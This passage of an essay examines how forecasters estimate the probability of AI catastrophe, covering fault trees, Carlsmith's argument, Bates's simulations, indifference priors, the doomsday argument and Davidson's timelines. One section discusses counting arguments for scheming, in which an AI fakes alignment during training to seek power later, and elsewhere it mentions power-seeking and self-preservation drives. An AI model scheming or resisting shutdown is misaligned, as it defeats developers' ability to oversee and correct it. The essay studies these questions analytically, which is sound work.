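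Engineers deal with multiple routes to a failure by drawing a fault tree. They put the failure at the top and work backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own. For example, a hospital loses power if the grid fails and its generator doesn't start, or if a fire destroys the switchboard. If the grid fails in 20% of years and the generator fails to start 2% of the time, that branch has a probability of 0.4% a year. A fire with a yearly probability of 0.1% brings the total to about 0.5%. Adding a condition under an AND gate can only lower the total, while adding a cause under an OR gate can only raise it.

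Carlsmith's argument is a fault tree with a single AND gate. If a forecaster accepted his 5%, and also gave a 3% chance to catastrophe through misuse and 2% to some third route, and if the three were independent, the total would be:

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.02) = 9.7%

The tree covers every route only if the forecaster can list them all, and she then needs a probability for each. The hospital's engineer can get the 2% from a log of test starts, but nobody has a comparable log for an AI takeover.

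Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out a small tree with two routes. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are then misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If they are not, it may still be "non-corrigible", with probability p₄, meaning that it will not correct its goals when circumstances change or its early goals turn out to be flawed. The probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is:

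p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody has elicited expert estimates of the four inputs. They chose illustrative values that roughly reproduce the totals that well-known people have given, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. This is the reverse of forecasting with a model, since the totals determine the inputs. The exercise does show how little a total reveals about the beliefs behind it:

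| Growiec and Prettner's name for the scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Probability of doom | Remaining if AI is never misaligned from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 12.5% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 8% |

The last column comes from setting p₃ to zero. In the "Machines of Loving Grace" scenario, completely solving the initial alignment problem would remove only a quarter of the risk, because most of the risk comes from AI that goes wrong later. A chain that stopped at initial misalignment would have put the risk at 9% instead of 20%. The tree also omits accidents and deliberate misuse, so Growiec and Prettner say that the total risk is higher than their analysis allows for. However, they assume that every misaligned AI that takes over leads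 to doom, which raises their estimate, whereas Carlsmith's last two premises allow some chance of avoiding it.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) used a more flexible structure. Its members, including David Manheim, mapped the main hypotheses in the debate over AI catastrophe and how they depend on one another, and built software into which users could enter probabilities. In such a network, a single uncertain fact, such as how hard AI is to control, can affect several later steps at once. This avoids the mistake in the five-step example, where the forecaster treated related steps as unrelated.

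A better structure needs many more inputs. A step that depends on three yes-or-no facts needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination. Unless somebody finds data for the new inputs, the model requires more judgment than before. Bates regarded the survey's numbers as a stopgap until MTAIR could supply definitive ones.

### Averaging over uncertain inputs

Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence is developed, and said that an estimate below 3% would change its priorities considerably. Bates's estimate was 1.6%, also assuming that the technology is developed. The estimate has no end date and covers only AI that is out of human control. Carlsmith's original credences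 give 7.9% by 2070 on the same assumption.

The difference comes mainly from how Bates treated uncertainty. Bates simulated 5,000 forecasts, each time picking a survey answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the six answers. A single low answer greatly reduces the product. If four answers are 60% and one is 10%, the product can't exceed 1.3%, whatever the sixth answer is. About half of the simulated forecasts came out below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates summarized the forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back to a probability. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and very small numbers lower it sharply.

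The objection to the geometric mean of the odds is that someone who is unsure which probability is right should use the arithmetic mean. Suppose a coin toss decides between two urns, one with 40% black balls and the other with 0.1%. The chance of drawing a black ball is the arithmetic mean, about 20%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%. A bookmaker who relied on it would charge £2.50 for a ticket that pays £100 if the ball is black, and would pay out about £20 per ticket on average.

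Bates borrowed the simulation method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations. The mean can mislead in that problem because the mean number of civilizations doesn't determine the probability that there are none. If there is a 90% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it holds a million other civilizations, the mean is 100,000, although we are probably alone. Bates averaged probabilities instead. Averaging an event's probability over the possible situations, weighted by how likely each one is, gives the event's overall probability. If the inputs vary independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so uncertainty about them doesn't by itself reduce that probability.

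A better defence of the geometric mean is that it can be a sensible way to pool different people's forecasts of the same event. If three forecasters say 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 3.7%, which depends almost entirely on the highest figure, while the geometric mean is 1%. The spread in Bates's data does come from disagreement between people. But Bates averaged 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each of which could combine answers from six respondents. This method ignores any tendency for people who are optimistic about one step to be optimistic about the next.

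The arithmetic mean is the right summary for deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk, and Bates reports that it was roughly in line with the Future Fund's own estimate. Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the distribution, and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The survey doesn't support so strong a claim, because the distribution describes how 42 people's opinions vary after a computer has shuffled them. It would describe the world only if the right answer were equally likely to be any of theirs.

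### Judgment, better judgment or a hybrid

Decomposed models fit awkwardly into the classification in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They are structured like model-based estimates, but in the AI examples nearly every input is someone's subjective probability.

A critic may conclude that such an estimate is judgment in the form of a model. Carlsmith's chain does badly on all three tests of a supporting model. Nobody has tested its structure on other cases, its inputs are almost entirely judgments, and it yields no smaller predictions that anyone could check. Carlsmith doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market, and he calls his numbers subjective and unstable. He also relies on reasoning outside the chain. He suspects that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, and he knows that he mostly discusses AI risk with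 friends and colleagues who worry about it more than most people do. He tried to allow for both when he chose his credences, and a sceptic who repeats his multiplication can't reproduce that adjustment.

Structure may also improve the judgment even if it adds no data. A sceptic can't examine the reasoning behind a bare "5%", whereas Carlsmith's reviewers could accept some of his credences, replace others and see how the total changed. Decomposition can also show where people disagree. In Bates's survey, experts and non-experts gave similar answers except on whether a misbehaving AI that already had the means to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity. The experts' average was 76% and the whole group's was 57%. Putting the experts' answer into the whole group's chain raises the total from 18.7% to 24.9%, which closes more than half of the gap between the two groups' totals. Bates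 overstates the effect of this step by attributing almost all of the gap to it, but it is clearly the step most worth debating.

The mathematician Gowers offers an example of how arguments can change such a judgment. In his October 2026 post, he describes the debate as a series of layers, with the arguments that first occur to people at the bottom, the common rejoinders above them, then the replies to those rejoinders, and so on. He admits that until recently his reasons for doubting the danger came from the bottom layer. When he recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI can't want to kill us unless it has wants, and it wasn't clear to him that AI has any.

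Carlsmith's definitions contain a reply to this. An APS system only needs to make plans in pursuit of an objective, and it might harm people because they were in the way, without hating them. Someone who finds this convincing has a reason to raise her credence that AI systems will seek power, but much less reason to change her mind about whether they would succeed. Gowers first planned to build his post around a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone, which is the kind of list an OR gate needs. He then read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and wrote mostly in response to that. He wants people who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons to realize that there are counterarguments to those reasons, which they need to address. He doesn't try to persuade his readers of any particular view of the risk.

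The talk *Will AI end everything?* had a similar effect on its audience. The speaker explained what went into one personal estimate of the risk, and the most common feedback was that the talk helped people think about the question themselves instead of deferring to others. This is a benefit, but an estimate that is easier to argue with is not necessarily more accurate. Researchers would need to test accuracy by comparing forecasts made with and without splitting the question into steps, using events whose outcomes they can observe.

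The third verdict treats decomposed models as hybrids and grades them by how much of the result rests on measured inputs. Suppose a bank wants the probability that attackers using AI will steal more than £10 million from it next year. In this invented example, its logs show 200 serious attempts a year. Security tests suggest that 2% of attempts get into the network, and that 5% of those reach the payment system. For the chance that an attacker who gets that far steals more than £10 million, the bank has only its staff's opinion, which is 10%. The expected number of such thefts is:

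200 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, or a probability of about 2%

If the staff's opinion could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the answer lies between 1% and 4%. The measured inputs may go out of date as attackers get better AI, but the bank would see that in its logs and could revise the inputs. A sceptic who distrusted the staff would still have to accept most of the calculation.

Carlsmith's estimate scores low by the same method. The date at which APS systems become feasible is its most measurable input, since forecasts of computing power bear on it. Even if his 65% for that premise were known to be exactly right, moving each of the other five premises up or down by ten points would give results from 1.9% to 10.9%. The highest result would fall from nearly eight times the lowest to a little under six times. His estimate is still mostly judgment, though its reasons are unusually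 well laid out, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it gives a sceptic little reason to accept the number.

A grade can improve as evidence comes in, and grading also shows which evidence would help most. Better records of AI incidents could eventually replace some of the judgment about how often AI systems in use seek power. If researchers confirmed Carlsmith's values for his first four premises, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure would be 13.5%. Ten percentage points of doubt about each of the last two premises would then leave the total between 3.4% and 6.7%, which is a narrow range by the standards of this debate. But a sceptic might put the chance that a failure of that size grows into the disempowerment of humanity at 1% instead of 40%. Her total would be 0.13%, and no measurement of the first four premises would show that she was wrong.

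## Indifference and maximum entropy as a further ground

A forecaster with nothing to measure might still set a probability by a general rule instead of an opinion. The oldest such rule is the principle of indifference. It needs no past cases or model of causes, and anyone can repeat the calculation, so it is the most obvious candidate for a fourth way to persuade a sceptic, besides the three in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it in passing, since Holmes gets his two-thirds by treating the busts alike.

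Suppose that exactly one of k possibilities must happen, and that nothing known favours any of them. Each then has a probability of:

P = 1/k

*An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) traces the principle of indifference to Jakob Bernoulli, although Keynes gave it its present name. Unlike Knight's a priori probability, the principle also covers someone who merely knows nothing about the cases, such as a person who has never heard of any of the six candidates in a foreign election. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that complete ignorance is rare, because people nearly always have some evidence. They must then judge that the evidence is evenly balanced, and it is hard to explain what "evenly balanced" means without mentioning probabilities.

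### The rule of succession

The formula 1/k makes no use of a track record. In 1774 Laplace found a way to include one, by applying indifference to the unknown chance p that an event happens in any one trial. Suppose every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all those values. For n + m trials the average is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a clean record of n trials will stay clean for m more, so:

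P(at least one event in the next m trials) = m / (n + m + 1)

For a single further trial this is 1/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had also seen one trial with the event and one without. More generally, if the event has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the next trial.

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. From 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, he calculated a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun won't rise tomorrow. But he recognized that anyone who understood what regulates the days would be far more confident, as *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts. The rule goes badly wrong when we ignore such knowledge. In a standard example repeated in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), it gives a ten-year-old child an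 11/12 chance of surviving another year and a man of 80 a higher chance, 81/82.

AI has a clean record too, and 74 years remain until 2100. The probability of a catastrophe by then depends on which record the forecaster uses:

| Record without an AI catastrophe | Starting assumption | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years since ChatGPT | Every annual chance equally likely | 94% |
| 70 years of AI research | Every annual chance equally likely | 51% |
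| 840 months of AI research | Every monthly chance equally likely | 51% |
| 70 years of AI research | Half the prior on "it can never happen" | 0.7% |
| 300,000 years of human existence | Every annual chance equally likely | 0.025% |

Switching from years to months makes almost no difference once the record is this long. The starting date, which Laplace's rule doesn't determine, changes the answer by a factor of thousands. If a forecaster rejects the longest record because nobody could have built an AI in the Stone Age, she should also reject most of the 70 years, because no program from those years could have taken over the world.

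The 0.7% comes from a variant by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Laplace's assumption gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero, so a forecaster who uses it can never come to believe that an event is impossible. If she gives that possibility half of her prior, it becomes more probable with each trial in which the event doesn't happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that the chance of the event in the next trial then falls in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n. Two people who agree on the 70 years could therefore still differ by a factor of 72 because only one of them allowed that AI catastrophe might be impossible.

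### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes generalized indifference to cases in which a forecaster knows something, but not enough to fix every probability. He used entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the possibilities:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Under the principle of maximum entropy, the forecaster considers every set of probabilities that fits what she knows and chooses the one with the highest entropy. If she knows only that there are k possibilities, she gives each a probability of 1/k. Suppose she knows only that a loaded die averages 4.5 over many throws, compared with 3.5 for a fair one. Many sets of probabilities would produce that average. The one with the highest entropy gives a six a probability of 35% and a one 5%, with the other faces in between.

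A forecaster might have good evidence of a 60% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2100, but none about what would follow. Maximum entropy would then assign 40% to no AGI, 30% to AGI without a catastrophe and 30% to AGI with one. The 60% itself has to come from a source other than maximum entropy. If there are infinitely many possibilities, she may need a further constraint to get any answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no general theory determines which constraint to use.

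### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Someone who treats every length as equally likely will say that the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having a side no longer than half a foot. Such a cube has faces of no more than a quarter of a square foot, so someone who treats every face area as equally likely will put the chance at 1/4. Someone who starts from volume will put it at 1/8. A person who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer length, area or volume. The mathematics of probability doesn't help them choose, because it contains no rigorous formulation of the principle of indifference, as *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains.

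*Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that even a short list of outcomes may be the wrong one. Indifference gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 1/3 if they are "no AGI", "AGI without a catastrophe" and "AGI with a catastrophe". If they are extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, the probability is 2/3. Maximum entropy has the same problem. The forecaster who got 30% would get 12% if she divided "AGI without a catastrophe" into four kinds of good outcome.

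The rule of succession also depends on the list of outcomes, though less so. With M possible outcomes, one that has never happened in n trials gets a probability of 1/(n + M). After 70 years without a catastrophe, the annual chance of one is 1/72 if the only outcomes listed are catastrophe and no catastrophe. Splitting catastrophe into extinction and disempowerment gives each a chance of 1/73, which nearly doubles the total chance of catastrophe.

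### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) replied that critics had applied indifference to the wrong things. He discussed a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, about a long straw tossed at random onto a circle. The problem is to find the chance that the part of the straw inside the circle is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits there. The chance is 1/2 if all distances between the straw and the centre are equally likely, 1/3 if all angles between the straw and the circle's edge are, and 1/4 if all positions for the midpoint of the part inside are.

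Jaynes observed that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position. If it has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when the circle is slightly enlarged or moved. Only the distribution that gives 1/2 meets this condition. Straws thrown in either of the other patterns would be distributed differently over a neighbouring circle, and nobody has the skill to throw them that way. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the results of 128 tosses closely matched his prediction. He concluded that we should be indifferent between problems we can't tell apart, and use their symmetries to determine which events are equally likely.

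Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same symmetries can lead to all three of Bertrand's answers, because what they require depends on how a person selects the chord, such as by throwing straws or by picking a point on the edge and then a direction. If Drory is right, Jaynes's answer relied on a fact about how straws fall as well as on the wording of the puzzle. Jaynes admitted that he couldn't see how to solve a similar puzzle about a mixture of water and wine, and suspected that it had too many symmetries for any answer to satisfy them all.

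The AI case has little symmetry. Exchanging the labels "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" changes the problem, since people are working to avoid catastrophe and it requires a series of events that its absence does not. The best candidate for a symmetry is the unit of time. The risk by 2100 can't depend on whether we count in years or months, so only the ratio of the future period (m) to the past one (n) should matter. With a long record, Laplace's formula is very nearly m/(n + m), which satisfies this condition. The square of that fraction also satisfies it, so the symmetry doesn't settle which formula to use, or when the past period starts.

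### The doomsday argument

The fraction m/(n + m) also appears in the doomsday argument, the best-known attempt to derive a probability of human extinction from indifference. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) sets out the argument's two main versions. In the version by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, we assume that we are observing humanity at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 2.5% chance that we are in the last fortieth of its history, in which case its future will be less than 1/39 as long as its past. If humanity is 200,000 years old, this gives a 2.5% chance that it will end within about 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues list this result alongside a 20% chance of extinction within a century, which comes from a different form of the argument.

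Such different answers arise partly because Gott's reasoning can be applied to births as well as years. Roughly 60 billion people have been born, and at 130 million births a year another 9.6 billion will follow by 2100. If we treat each place in the order of births as equally likely to be ours, the chance that the last human is born by 2100 is 9.6/(60 + 9.6), or 14%. If we treat each year of a 300,000-year history that way, the chance is 0.025%. As with the cubes, the answer depends on which quantity we treat as uniform, because births have come much faster in recent centuries and equal periods of time therefore contain very unequal numbers of people.

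A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* (2021) goes further by counting only people interested in when advanced AI will arrive. If their number is growing exponentially, the median arrival date is one doubling away.

The other version, by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, uses Bayes' rule. Imagine that humanity will total either 200 billion people or 200 trillion, and that you start with a 10% credence in the smaller total. Your own place in the order of births, around the 60 billionth, is one of 200 billion in the first case and one of 200 trillion in the second. It is therefore 1,000 times as probable if the total is small:

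(0.1 × 1,000) / (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1) = 99%

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) develops the main objection. You had to exist before you could have a place in the order, and a history with 1,000 times as many people may have been 1,000 times as likely to include you. This self-indication assumption multiplies the weight of the larger total by 1,000 and returns your credence to exactly 10%. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković found the arguments for the assumption flawed or inconclusive. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) objects that anyone who adopted it, in any century, would believe that they lived unusually early in history. Critics also point out that it favours any cosmological theory with enough observers, before astronomers have tested the theory.

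Even someone who accepts the doomsday argument must decide who counts. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that the same person can run it once for *Homo sapiens* and again for the whole genus *Homo*. The argument also bears on extinction from all causes together, not from AI specifically, and disempowerment doesn't affect it if people go on having children.

### Counting an AI's possible goals

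Some arguments for individual steps in a model of AI catastrophe also rely on indifference. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This claim is about the set of possible objectives, so to turn it into a probability that a real AI will seek power, we have to treat the AI's goal as something like a random draw from that set.

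Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies such a count to scheming, in which an AI pretends during training to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. An AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to scheme, because behaving well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal afterwards. Far fewer goals would lead it to behave well sincerely. Carlsmith thinks some version of this counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for expecting scheming, including those he finds most persuasive. He claims only that the possibility deserves substantial weight because a model could become a schemer in so many ways, not that every goal is equally likely.

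Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. The number of rules that fit those examples has about 430 million digits, and virtually all of the rules give wrong answers to nearly every other sum. By a counting argument, the network should therefore fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalize. An inability to represent the bad rules doesn't explain this, because in another experiment researchers deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else.

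Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is false. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted form, which applies only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, this form might permit assigning probabilities by counting possible goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the behaviour explains the goals, because an AI learns many habits and people then describe some of them as a goal.

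In the comments, Hubinger replied that they should have counted the settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of the rules the network could follow. Simple rules leave more of the parameters free. If a setting has ten binary digits, 128 settings produce a rule that needs only three of them, while only one setting produces a rule that needs all ten. Counting settings thus predicts that networks will generalize. Some research supports the premise that more settings produce simple rules. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a study in which randomly chosen parameters mostly produced simple functions, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that functions a small network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of a bigger network's settings.

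Weighting by simplicity defends counting against the parody, but the conclusion then depends on whether scheming is simpler than sincere good behaviour for a network, which nobody has measured. Another commenter asked what the count still contributes if simplicity determines the weights. The commenter also cited an experiment in which an AI was trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The AI learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this, even though countless bizarre goals would have fitted those episodes just as well.

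Carlsmith had already identified training as the main weakness of the counting argument. If each of 100 adjustments eliminates half of the remaining goals, they can reduce 10^30 candidates to one. But training can only eliminate goals that lead to worse behaviour in training. A sufficiently capable schemer would behave well whatever it wanted, so its good behaviour would be no evidence against any particular goal. The AI in the video game was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment is weak evidence about an AI that could. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training shapes an AI's goals before the AI is capable of deception.

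A more basic worry is that the list of possible goals may not resemble the goals developers would give an AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses the example of an AI that does terrible harm because its only aim is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and argues that we can't assume a superintelligent system would understand instructions so crudely. The 2022 work replies that an AI might fully understand what people meant and still pursue something else. This is possible, but counting possible goals doesn't show how likely it is.

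*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the choice of what to count with Bertrand's puzzle. A critic responded that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of goals, unless someone built a preference for them into it. The author accepted that such a count was a reasonable place to start, but noted that most DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably give it no legs, and selection can still produce legs without much difficulty. The critic, using what he admitted were the first numbers that came to mind, put the odds that a random superintelligence would be friendly at 1 in 10^9999. He raised this to about 20% after allowing for training on human data, and to perhaps 50% after further training, so his final estimate depends almost entirely on his opinion about training.

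Belrose and Pope's own conclusion, that the chance of AI systems spontaneously becoming schemers is perhaps 0.1% or less, has the same weakness. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't show that it is improbable. They do give separate reasons, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly. Those reasons are worth investigating, but they don't support a figure as precise as 0.1%.

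### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most careful use of such rules in this field is Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which estimates when AGI will arrive. Davidson asked what someone should have believed about this in 2021 after 65 years in isolation, knowing only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI. He began with Laplace's rule. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI in the next 16 years, that is, by 2036.

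Davidson rejected this figure because of what the rule implies about 1956. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. With two-year trials the ten-year figure would have been 83%, and with monthly ones 99%. He therefore let the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first trial. If that is 1/N, and the other settings stay as in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes:

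P(success in the next m trials) = m / (n + m + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. Davidson preferred an N of 300 for yearly trials, which reduces the 20% to 4%. An N of 1,000 gives about 1%, and an N of 100 gives 9%.

He chose this range by looking at reference classes. In one, he listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had deliberately pursued, with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He also tried counting researchers' working years or growth in computing power instead of calendar years, which gave central estimates of 8% and 15%. After weighting the versions by intuition, and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI will never happen, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His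 low and high estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%.

A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary by the research group Epoch AI, objected that talk of a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense. Davidson had partly anticipated this by comparing his approach with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the two agreed to within a factor of two. The trials are a device for spreading probability over time, so they needn't correspond to real attempts.

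His method deliberately leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how quickly they are advancing, because he wanted a prior that forecasters could then update. AI has improved so much since 2021 that this evidence should now count for far more than his 8% prior.

The method is harder to use for catastrophe. With yearly trials from 1956, an N of 300 gives a 17% chance by 2100, and an N of 10,000 gives 0.7%. Davidson could narrow N by looking at how long other technologies took. To do the same, a forecaster of AI catastrophe would have to use the reference classes whose rates differ widely.

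### When little evidence follows

With plentiful evidence, people who start from very different priors can reach similar estimates, as did the two people who learned how many of 10,000 houses had burned. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can only update on indirect evidence, which leaves their estimates far apart. A warning sign that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would raise the 51% from Laplace's rule to 76%, but the 0.025% only to 0.07%. Raising the lower figure to 50% would take evidence that is about 4,000 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

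Beard and colleagues rate the doomsday argument and similar reasoning "very low" on every criterion except ease of use. They still see a role for such arguments, because sparse evidence makes priors unusually important and any technique that improves them is valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI risk mostly reflect the priors people brought to the field, but they count this against the forecasts.

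A stated rule is easier to examine than a hunch. A sceptic can see that the 51% depends on assuming that the AI programs of 1960 were as dangerous as today's, and can ask for a different starting date. A forecaster can also check her own prior by working out what it would have implied in 1956, as Davidson did. But she has no record to show that her rule is better than the sceptic's, so she can defend the number only by defending her choice of rule, which is a personal judgment.

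## Personal probability and what it can justify

Every way of estimating the probability of AI catastrophe has turned out to need some personal judgment, so it matters how much that judgment can justify on its own. The theory of personal probability has one firm requirement, that a forecaster's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. The usual argument for this requirement is about bets.

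### The betting argument

Recall the ticket that pays £100 if a certain event happens. The betting argument, which goes back to Ramsey, assumes that a forecaster would sell the ticket as readily as buy it at the price that matches her degree of belief. It concludes that her degrees of belief ought to obey three rules:

1. No degree of belief is below 0.
2. Her degree of belief in anything that must be true is 1.
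3. If two events can't both happen, her degree of belief that one or the other will happen is the sum of her degrees of belief in each.

Anyone who breaks these rules will find a set of bets fair even though together they guarantee her a loss. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to human extinction by AI, 5% to permanent disempowerment without extinction, and 8% to "one or the other". A bookmaker offers tickets that pay £100 if the named event happens. He sells her a ticket on each of the first two for £5 and buys a ticket on "one or the other" from her for £8, which leaves her £2 down. If neither event happens, no ticket pays out. If one of them happens, she collects £100 on one ticket and owes £100 on another. Either way she loses £2. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If she had given 12% to "one or the other", the bookmaker could have reversed all three bets and still made £2.

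She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also gives Hájek's objection that she would be guaranteed a profit if she and the bookmaker swapped sides on every bet. And nobody could settle a bet on extinction. A better reading, closer to what Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind, is that the bets reveal an inconsistency. Even if she never bets, the forecaster is making a mistake by valuing a pair of tickets at £10 and a third ticket at £8 when the pair pays out in exactly the same circumstances as the third.

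In 1955 the mathematicians John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, which is roughly that if someone's degrees of belief obey the rules, no finite set of bets at her own prices can guarantee her a loss. This is why coherence permits so much disagreement. A person who thinks catastrophe 1% likely will price a ticket on it at £1 and a ticket against it at £99. Someone who thinks it 90% likely will price them at £90 and £10. Each pair adds up to £100, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either person alone. A middleman could buy the ticket on catastrophe from the first for £1, sell an identical one to the second for £90 and keep £89 whatever happened, but both would consider their trades fair.

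People with very different estimates often differ in related beliefs too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Each set of beliefs is consistent, so a consistency test would not rule out either.

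Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Learning the arguments might make these experts worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them. Also, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

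### Judgment without stated reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's judgment needs a basis in frequencies or a model, like any other estimate, and that appealing to judgment only lets the forecaster avoid showing one.

Skilled judgment is a good test of this claim. Suppose an experienced nurse can tell that a newborn baby is ill before any instrument can, but can't say what she noticed. The hospital records her predictions, and of 100 babies she gave a 30% chance of needing intensive care, 31 needed it. Parents now have a good reason to take her next "30%" seriously, even if they have no idea how she does it.

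Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the nurse does have an inductive basis, since she has seen thousands of babies. They accept that people often can't put their intuitive reasoning into words. That experience probably is what made her accurate. But their argument is about what can persuade a sceptic, and the hospital's record can do that even if nobody ever works out her method. The support is still a frequency, as Knight saw when he wrote about tabulating a person's errors, but it measures how often she is right, not how often babies are ill.

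People rely on AI forecasters because of their scores. Alexander reports that these forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. They can give reasons for a forecast, but a user can't be sure that those reasons produced it.

The nurse found out within a day or so whether each baby was ill. This feedback trained her judgment and let the hospital check it. Nobody has had such feedback about AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record can justify trusting a forecaster who doesn't explain her estimates, and they call such records invaluable for geopolitical events. They deny that any record can justify trusting a forecast of extinction, so their conclusion depends on whether a record on other questions can substitute for a record on extinction.

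### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. Cosmos Institute points out that only a group of forecasts can be calibrated, not a single one. Calibration alone also doesn't make her forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which days will be wet.

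Scoring rules reward her for telling the days apart as well. If she gives an event a probability p, the Brier score is:

(p − x)²

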